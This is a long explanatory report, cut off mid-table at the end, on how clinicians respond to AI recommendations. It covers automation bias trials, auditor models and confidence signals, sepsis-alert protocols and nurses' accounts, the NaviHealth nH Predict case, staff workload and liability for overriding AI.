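The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone, without the patient's age or history. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice was right about 79% of the time and raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

In one study, physicians improved by 25.8 points with only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points with a written rationale. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference was not statistically significant (the preprint gives p = 0.27), so the study does not establish that explanations made physicians less accurate.

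Wrong advice did not significantly change the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Lead author Orson Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. He may well be right, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time cannot become much less accurate. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway, copying the AI's wrong answer does not change her score. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's mistake would better test their resistance to wrong advice.

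The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would miss both misleading moles only 9% of the time, so the label fits lay people fairly well. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two misleading images 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that significantly more students than physicians scored as deferential. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that experience protects doctors from bad advice, but students would also have scored as more deferential if they simply knew less dermatology.

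Written rationales did help physicians judge their own answers. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written rationales, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who can tell when they might be wrong can ask a colleague before acting.

The researchers report that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes in both groups when that answer was wrong. They base this on the share of participants labeled deferential. Among lay people, that share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians shown written rationales, it was 19 points higher, but that is a difference of only three or four people, since there were about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order. The weakness of the label matters less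 here because random assignment should have put equally skilled physicians in both orders.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. People who had seen the AI first could also reconsider each image with the AI's answer hidden, an option that hospital software is unlikely to offer. The result does not rule out harm from bad advice, because gains from good advice could have offset it.

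### Explanation formats among radiologists

Earlier research had cast doubt on explanations as a safeguard. In a randomised survey by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians used AI to help diagnose hospital patients described in written cases. Biased models made their diagnoses worse, and explanations did not undo the harm. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, cite the survey as evidence that clinicians rely too much on such systems and fail to recognise biased predictions.

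A more recent trial had more favorable results for explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. Others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

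| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than those in every other group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

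The table doesn't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. They did better with step-by-step reasoning partly because they accepted more of the right advice, and partly because GPT-4 gave more right answers when asked to reason that way. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. That restriction also excluded many cases where advice could have made a difference, so this comparison is not decisive either.

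The step-by-step format gave wrong advice on only four of the 20 cases, and each format was wrong on a somewhat different set, so the trial is weak evidence that this format helps radiologists reject bad advice. It is reasonable evidence that the format helps them use good advice.

Radiologists shown the list of five diagnoses followed its first choice in most of the cases where that choice was wrong. Designers might not expect this, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list seems to encourage that. The researchers suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so people stop thinking about what might be missing. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a related risk called functional fixedness, in which a plausible AI suggestion makes clinicians less likely to consider rarer alternatives.

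### Wrong advice to trained physicians

If explanations don't reliably expose errors, a hospital might train its doctors to look for errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

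Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to read the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points. Physicians who received flawed advice also made the right first-choice diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

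Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information, not of automation. Physicians who read the same errors in a textbook, or heard them from a consultant, might have done just as badly. The trial cannot rule this out, because all the deliberate errors came from ChatGPT. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), treats a bigger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap would be just as big if physicians trusted every source equally. To test whether the source matters, the researchers would need another group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

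The objection is sound, and it affects what a hospital should do. Reminding doctors that an AI makes mistakes could help if they believe it when they would have doubted a colleague. But if they would have believed the same advice from anyone, a general reminder is less useful than identifying the particular recommendation that is wrong. Either way, 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

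### A traffic light for each recommendation

The group tested both remedies together in its second trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians to work through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had training in AI, at least ten hours of it according to the ClinicalTrialsFinder page of the same title.

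One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two signals. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, shown to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was specific to the case and consisted of a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both derived from the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, although the true effect could be quite small. The trial cannot show which signal was responsible, because these physicians all saw both.

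A benchmark score is the same for every patient, so it can make doctors more or less willing to follow the AI but does not help them identify which advice to reject. By itself, it would tend to raise or lower overrides of right and wrong recommendations together, as cognitive forcing did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A light that changes from case to case could increase overrides of wrong recommendations without increasing overrides of right ones. A hospital that wants doctors to override selectively would therefore have more reason to favor the light, but the trial did not test this reasoning.

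### When the light is wrong

A traffic-light confidence signal can show red for good advice or green for bad advice. A false red wastes the doctor's time and may lead her to discard a correct recommendation. A false green is more dangerous because it gives her a second reason to believe an error she might otherwise have caught. The published results do not separate the cases where the signal was right from those where it was wrong.

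Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong recommendations and clinicians override 40 of them without a confidence light. With the light, they override 60% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 10% of those marked green, because they have learned to relax when they see green. If the light marks 80 of the errors red, clinicians override 48 of those and two of the rest, or 50 in all. If it marks only 40 red, they override 24 of those and six of the rest, or 30 in all. That is 10 fewer than without the light, so patients would have been safer without it.

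| Errors marked red | Errors overridden | Compared with no light |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 50 | 10 more |
| 60 of 100 | 40 | No difference |
| 40 of 100 | 30 | 10 fewer |

With these invented figures, the light helps only if it flags more than 60% of the errors. That threshold depends on how much less carefully clinicians check when the light is green, so a hospital would need to measure this change in checking as well as the light's accuracy.

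Deliberate errors may be unusually easy to detect with a light. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and three other models had a fair chance of detecting them. When a model makes an error of its own, models with similar training may well make the same one and give the advice a high rating.

Current models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, showed 200 biopsied skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which picked the right diagnosis from six options in 84 and 85 cases, respectively. Both models identified an invasive melanoma on the ear as a harmless growth and said the patient could go home.

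If one of those models had advised a doctor about that patient and the other had controlled the light, the light would have been green. A small image-recognition network with a 2015 design, which Lynch had trained further on skin images, identified the lesion correctly. Overall, it identified 125 of the 200 lesions correctly. A light built from a different kind of system might therefore catch errors that three language models would all miss.

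Any such light still depends on the patient's record. If the record doesn't mention heart failure, Dr Hale could see a green light beside the fluid order. A light that showed which facts the models had used would at least give her a chance to notice what was missing.

### Auditor models

An auditor model is a second model that estimates whether the main model is likely to be wrong about a particular patient or is especially uncertain. If so, it goes further than a confidence light and hides the prediction. The clinician then decides as she would have without AI, so she can't follow a wrong prediction.

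Brown and colleagues tested the idea on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a Boston hospital. One main model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The researchers tried three auditors for each model and scored the results by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every patient who had the outcome ranked above every patient who did not.

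| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions lost most of the benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, showing every prediction made performance much worse, and the auditors prevented most or all of that decline. But clinicians at the Boston hospital would have done even better with no AI, and at Vanderbilt the best auditor improved on clinicians alone by less than 0.01. A hospital whose AI is worse than its staff could get nearly all of the auditors' benefit by switching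 the AI off.

The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how the clinicians would have responded to the AI. No clinician saw these predictions. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction if the patient was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted one prediction in five, chosen at random. They changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had.

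Changing the one-in-five rate made little difference to the findings. A bigger limitation is that the simulated clinicians follow rules that ignore whether a prediction looks right, so only the auditor can catch errors. Real clinicians catch some errors themselves and would probably gain less from an auditor. The records also make some good decisions look bad. If a nurse gave a patient high priority and quick treatment kept him out of intensive care, the simulation would count the nurse's assessment as wrong.

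A simulation like this is an easy way to reject bad ideas before anyone tries them on patients, but it provides little evidence of how real clinicians would interpret a missing prediction. Brown and colleagues warn that users might learn to assume that any prediction they see is right, which would strengthen automation bias. If the main model later became less accurate and nobody updated the auditor, users would be trusting predictions that were no longer reliable.

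Clinicians might also be wrongly reassured when the system shows nothing, as the readers in the breast-screening experiment by Taib and colleagues seem to have been. If Dr Hale saw no sepsis banner, she couldn't tell whether the model had rated the patient as low risk or the auditor had hidden a high-risk warning. A short message that the system has no reliable estimate for this patient would remove the ambiguity and prompt her to look more carefully.

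### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also withhold its recommendations for every patient and show only the evidence behind them, such as what is unusual about the case or what happened to similar patients, leaving the clinician to decide what to do. In the mental health crisis experiment, recommendations from a biased AI biased people's decisions, but descriptive flags from the same AI did not.

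Sepsis treatment is a harder test because experts often disagree about it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors in specialist intensive-care training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated patients. Each doctor saw a different AI display for each of three patients and no AI for the fourth. The displays drew on the records of about 100 similar patients. Some gave a recommendation, while others showed the patient's unusual features, the risk of a bad outcome, or what earlier doctors had done.

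Unusual features made doctors look more closely. One display listed a patient's history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this spent extra time resolving the contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The display prompted the doctors to check, but they reached the opposite conclusion to the one the AI would have suggested.

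Listing the features that the patient shared with similar patients had no visible effect. This fits the dermatology study, where people did better than the AI on atypical cases and the AI did better when the signs were subtle. A display that shows where a case departs from the usual pattern seems to help doctors more than one that shows the case is typical.

Displays without a recommendation can still steer doctors. For a patient called Richard, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, even if only as an option to look up. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw no display. Nine of those 12 gave them. In four other cases, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few earlier doctors had chosen it. A designer influences the decision by choosing which options to list, and doctors may find it harder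 to notice that influence than to disagree with an explicit recommendation.

Sivaraman and colleagues studied how doctors reasoned but did not measure whether their decisions were better for patients. Only five or six doctors saw each combination of patient and display. The study shows that evidence can change a doctor's mind, but not that it does so for the better more often than a recommendation would.

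The doctors' preferences suggest where such displays might fit. For decisions that guidelines largely settle, such as starting treatment quickly when they first suspect sepsis, they didn't want new information and expected the AI only to confirm their plan. They were more interested when guidelines didn't cover the decision, such as when to withdraw treatment from a patient who was slowly recovering. One doctor asked for "true data", meaning concrete figures about comparable patients. Several wanted to form their own impression before seeing the unusual features.

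An evidence-only display leaves the judgement to the clinician, so no one has to know in advance which predictions are unreliable, as an auditor must. But she spends more time on every patient, including the many for whom a recommendation would have been right. If the AI is much more accurate than the clinician, withholding its recommendations will also lose some of that accuracy, as it did in the triage simulation. The display suits a decision like the one about Deborah's fluid better than one where a well-tested AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician.

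The banner could show Dr Hale the facts that don't fit sepsis, instead of its conclusion: no fever, no known source of infection and a previous admission for heart failure. The admission would appear only if someone had recorded it. If the patient's heart is failing for the first time tonight, the signs are in his neck veins and ankles, and she will have to record them herself.

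## Hierarchy, discipline and workload

Suppose Dr Hale has examined her patient, recorded his swollen ankles and bulging neck veins, and is sure that two litres of fluid would be a mistake. Although she can untick the box on the screen, she may still sign for the fluid because the hospital's protocol calls for it, because a consultant would have to agree to leave it out, or because she expects to be blamed if she turns out to be wrong. On a busy enough night, she would not have had time to examine him.

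### When an alert becomes an order

A sepsis model only estimates risk, but a hospital can write a protocol that requires staff to respond to every high estimate with blood tests, antibiotics and fluid. Treatment then starts before anyone has decided that the patient has sepsis. A nurse who thinks the model is wrong has to challenge the protocol, and usually whoever is running the shift.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he was listening to the ambulance report, the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

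When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid properly, so a large dose might end up in her lungs. He explained this to the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and stepped in.

Accounts differ on what the physician ordered. Scientific American reports that the woman received dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*, which draws on Associated Press reporting, says she received fluid slowly. Either way, she did not get the large, fast dose of fluid in the protocol. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams.

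A different screen could have helped before the argument began. If the alert had included a warning that dialysis patients need a physician's review before receiving fluid, the charge nurse would probably have called a physician. But the software would have needed a record of the dialysis, and the woman had only just arrived. Once Hart mentioned the catheter, the charge nurse knew the most important fact and still repeated the instruction, so displaying that fact on a screen would have added little.

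An override button would not have helped Hart either, because the instruction he had to refuse came from a superior. The outcome depended on a physician being within earshot. A rule that sent any nurse's objection straight to a physician would have left the patient's safety less to chance.

Hospitals have good reason to want staff to act quickly on these alerts. UC San Diego's *Study* reports that sepsis kills about 350,000 adults a year in the United States, and that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 17% when the university's emergency departments used an AI warning system. The researchers compared periods before and after the system's introduction, so other changes may have contributed. But if such alerts save lives, some patients could die because a nurse stopped to question each one.

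*Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that the designers of an AI-driven sepsis tool chose to send its alerts to emergency nurses rather than physicians. The alerts therefore reach someone who is already near the patient. However, in a hospital where nurses need a physician's permission to depart from the protocol, the nurse who receives an alert can follow it but can't override it alone.

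An alert can also call for a closer look without prescribing a treatment. Researchers at Columbia University developed CONCERN, which estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, its alerts prompt the nurse to work out what is going on, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. In UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason says that a randomised trial of the system found significant reductions in deaths and sepsis. The trial shows that an alert can help patients while leaving the next step to the nurse, though it doesn't show that a mandatory protocol would have done worse.

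### Permission and punishment

An alert flagged one of Melissa Beebe's patients as having sepsis. Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure the algorithm was wrong because it had not taken his leukaemia into account, but she did what the alert required. According to Becker's Hospital Review, summarising a Wall Street Journal account, she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol when the system flagged a patient. She would need a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong.

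Beebe drew the patient's blood, although doing so could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. She told the Journal that she felt "moral distress" at knowing what was right and being unable to do it.

UC Davis described the rules differently. It said that protocols such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert were recommended but not required, and that nurses who strongly disagreed should use their clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said that nurses would not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care."

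Both accounts could be sincere. A hospital can have a lenient written policy while staff on the ward believe the rules are stricter, perhaps because of how a manager once reacted. Beebe acted on what she expected to happen. The hospital's exception for blatant departures may not have reassured her much, since a nurse could easily fear that ignoring a sepsis protocol would count as one.

Skipping the test might still have been unwise, even though the result was negative. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the body's defences against infection, so sepsis is a serious danger for these patients, and a blood test is a small harm by comparison. A hospital could reasonably want a second opinion before a nurse skipped the test. The case is better evidence of how a clinician comes to act against her own judgement than of harm to a patient.

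Beebe expected to be punished if she overrode the alert and was wrong, but nobody would blame her if she followed a false alert and the patient had an unnecessary blood test. Under these incentives, even a nurse who is 95% sure that an alert is false has a personal reason to comply, because overriding it carries a one-in-twenty chance of discipline and complying carries none.

A better interface would have solved part of Beebe's problem. She said she couldn't know why the algorithm rated a patient as septic. If the alert had shown that it was triggered by, for example, an abnormal white blood cell count, which leukaemia can cause without sepsis, she could have explained her objection to a physician in a sentence. But she would still have had to make the call and would still have worried about what would happen if she was wrong, even if the override menu had taken fewer clicks.

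Punishing overrides may also make staff worse at judging when to override. Clinicians in the same account warned that colleagues penalised for overriding will come to rely more on the AI. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains others, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. A hospital could not easily tell these nurses from Beebe in its records, because they all follow the alert.

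### What nurses report

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has tried to measure how common such experiences are. The best-known finding from its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 members is that 29% of respondents said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgement, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*.

In its announcement of the survey, National Nurses United specified that the 29% were unable to change AI-generated assessments, such as pain scores and wound assessments, in facilities that use devices to capture images and sound. In facilities with software that predicts a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not modify the scores.

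A clinician who can't change a score may still be free to act against it. Dr Hale can't edit the model's estimate of her patient's sepsis risk, but she can withhold the fluid. This freedom is of little use when a score helps determine staffing, because a nurse who disregards a score that is too low still doesn't get more help on the ward. In one survey of nurses, half of the respondents said that their employers used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said that the results did not match their own assessments.

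The union came closer to asking about overrides in an earlier survey of 1,042 nurses. Of those surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Among that 24%, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The 31% is fewer than 80 people, about 7% of everyone surveyed.

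The surveys are good evidence that some nurses believe they are not allowed to override AI, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common that belief is among nurses in general. All the respondents to the 2024 survey belonged to a union that was campaigning against the introduction of AI, and the announcement, which called for an immediate pause, gave no response rate. Nurses with a bad experience had more reason to answer.

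Surveys from outside the union found more favourable views of AI. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, more than 500 US nurses expressed strong belief in its potential, though few used it widely. McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation surveyed 7,200 nurses for *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery* and found optimism, along with a wish for more say in how hospitals use AI. McKinsey, a consultancy, advises hospitals and so has interests of its own. Nurses who are enthusiastic about AI may still need permission to refuse a particular recommendation.

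Fear of blame may also matter less in some specialties. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one AI developer, most of whom used or were evaluating AI tools. They largely welcomed the tools, and those who discussed image-based diagnosis did not see accountability as a significant obstacle. They worried about overreliance and less critical review of the AI's results. A specialist reading a scan usually has the authority to disagree with the software, an authority Beebe believed she lacked.

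### Psychological safety

Researchers study the fear of speaking up under the name of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without being punished or humiliated. They usually measure it with a survey from Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Team members rate their agreement with seven statements, for instance that colleagues often hold a mistake against the person who made it, and researchers combine the answers into a team score.

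An earlier study by Edmondson found that better-led hospital units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to report mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that made it safer for staff to disagree might see recorded overrides of AI recommendations rise even if the AI had not become worse.

Rank also affects how safe people feel. In *Making It Safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive-care units. Physicians felt safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists, but the differences were smaller in units whose leaders invited others' views and showed they valued them. Hart's charge nurse had a chance to do this when Hart pointed out the catheter.

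Teaching people to speak up does not always work. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a trial in which anaesthesiologists took a workshop on challenging colleagues either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it beforehand were not significantly more likely to speak up during the operation. A workshop can teach people how to phrase a challenge, but it can't change how their colleagues at the hospital will respond.

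These four studies examined people challenging other people, and none involved AI. They apply fairly directly to Hart, who had to contradict a charge nurse, and to Beebe, who would have had to call a physician. They apply less well to a radiologist who disagrees with a score that nobody else will look at. To test whether psychological safety affects how staff respond to AI, researchers could measure it on several wards and see whether staff on wards with higher scores rejected more of an AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones.

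Staff may also need to object to an AI tool as a whole. UC Davis tried the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. Beebe, who is also a union representative, asked to meet hospital leaders before the device arrived. She told Scientific American that she and other nurses came across as resistant to technology when they raised questions. She found the alerts vague and said that nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster. After about a year, the hospital decided against adopting the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Hospital leaders might have learned this sooner if they had taken the nurses' questions more seriously at the start.

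### Staff held to a prediction

An employer can discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm, without forbidding it, by judging them on how closely their results match its predictions. Former employees of NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, say this happened to them. Their work concerned how long an insurer would pay for nursing-home care, not bedside treatment.

NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how many days they will need in a nursing home. Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, follow the patients and can approve more days. If they don't, the case goes to a company physician, who decides whether to stop payment.

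Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that NaviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. For 2023, the company tightened the target to less than 1%. Three former case managers said that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

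The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so shorter stays could offset a long one, but it still left very little room. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, or 459 days in all. A 3% margin allows almost 14 extra days in total, and a 1% margin allows fewer than five. One patient who catches pneumonia and needs another week would put the case manager over the 1% limit unless others went home earlier than predicted.

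Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She said that when a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery reached his predicted discharge date but could not yet manage the stairs at home, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom.

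UnitedHealth denies using the algorithm, or encouraging employees to use it, to refuse care. It told STAT that the 1% target was one of several performance measures, that it was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company adds that only physicians, not case managers, can deny coverage, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

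Even if that is true, a target could affect what happens before a case reaches a physician. According to the same filing, case managers use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, although they set the dates using their own judgement. A case manager worried about meeting her target might review a patient earlier, or refer him to a physician when she could have approved more days herself. The physician could then decide without looking at the prediction, but it would already have influenced which cases arrived and when.

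Ross and Herman also found a 2019 case in which a NaviHealth physician cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a woman with a shattered shoulder no longer qualified for coverage. A judge later found that she had been owed more than three weeks of further treatment. The case involved a different insurer and predated UnitedHealth's purchase of NaviHealth, so it is weak evidence of the company's later practice.

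Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and fires employees who deviate from an algorithm's projections. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

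The lawsuit may show how much the targets mattered. In March 2026, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the case managers and physicians who make recommendations about this care. The documents must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans began using the algorithm, so the families can compare how the company treated staff before and after.

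As of September 2026, the court had not decided whether the allegations were true. At a hearing that month, recorded in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), it gave the families until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence. The families had not yet asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of all affected policyholders, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

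The 90% error rate that reports of the lawsuit often attribute to the algorithm is the share of denials that were reversed when patients challenged them, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. By the complaint's estimate, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm's predictions were wrong.

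A hospital could create the same pressure with good intentions. Dr Hale's hospital already lists patients who did not get the full sepsis treatment on time. If it judged doctors by how many of their patients were on the list, withholding fluid from a man with heart failure would count against her as much as forgetting to give it. The hospital could avoid this by leaving out patients whose doctor had recorded a medical reason for departing from the treatment, though somebody would have to check that the reasons were sound.

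### The time to check

Some staff are allowed to override recommendations and are not afraid to, but lack the time to find out whether they should. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

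The time a doctor spends checking recommendations is the number received in a shift multiplied by the minutes each check takes. In an invented example, Dr Hale has received 11 alerts in the three hours since midnight, a rate that would give her 44 in a 12-hour shift. A glance at the chart takes her two minutes, and a proper check, in which she examines the patient, takes ten.

| Alerts per shift | Minutes per check | Total time | Share of a 12-hour shift |
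|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 minutes | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 14% |
| 44 | 2 | 1 hour 28 minutes | 12% |
| 44 | 10 | 7 hours 20 minutes | 61% |

If her other work leaves 90 minutes for checking, she can check nine of the 44 alerts properly. With a false-alarm rate of 88%, like that of the Epic sepsis model, about 31 of the remaining 35 will be false. Following them all would mean treating those patients for sepsis they don't have, while dismissing them all would mean missing about four real cases. She could do a little better by glancing at each chart, but this patient's chart would not have shown his neck veins.

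Clicks account for little of this time. Even if Dr Hale overrode all 44 recommendations at 25 seconds each, she would spend 18 minutes on the override menu, compared with more than seven hours on proper checks. A hospital that perfected only the menu would save her enough time to examine one or perhaps two more patients.

NaviHealth's case managers described a similar shortage of time. One had 27 patients, and the number rose to 40 during one week. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time per patient from about 89 minutes to 60, including records, meetings and conversations with the patient or family. The case manager doubted the algorithm's estimate for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder and heart failure, but told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to process everything correctly. A case manager with that workload may suspect that a prediction is wrong but lack the time to gather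 evidence against it.

Requiring doctors to check every alert doesn't give them time to do it. The hospital could add staff or have the software send fewer alerts, ideally by removing false ones. If it eliminated half the false alarms in Dr Hale's shift and kept all the real alerts, about 25 alerts would remain, and checking them properly would still take more than four hours. She has only 90 minutes to spare, so she would need either fewer than ten alerts a night or a colleague to share the wards.

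## Liability and the legal right to override

If Dr Hale had a colleague to share the wards, she would have time to examine her patients, but fear of a lawsuit might still stop her from overriding the AI. Lawmakers can influence her decision by regulating what the software displays, how her employer may treat her afterwards, or which defences a court will accept when treatment harms a patient.

### Who gets the blame

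A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the standard as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. A court would therefore compare the doctor's conduct with that of other doctors, and neither following nor overriding the AI would automatically determine whether the doctor was negligent.

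| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | The patient gets the right treatment, and blame is unlikely | The fluid floods the patient's lungs. She is at fault if a careful doctor would have noticed his heart failure, but the hospital and the manufacturer may share the blame |
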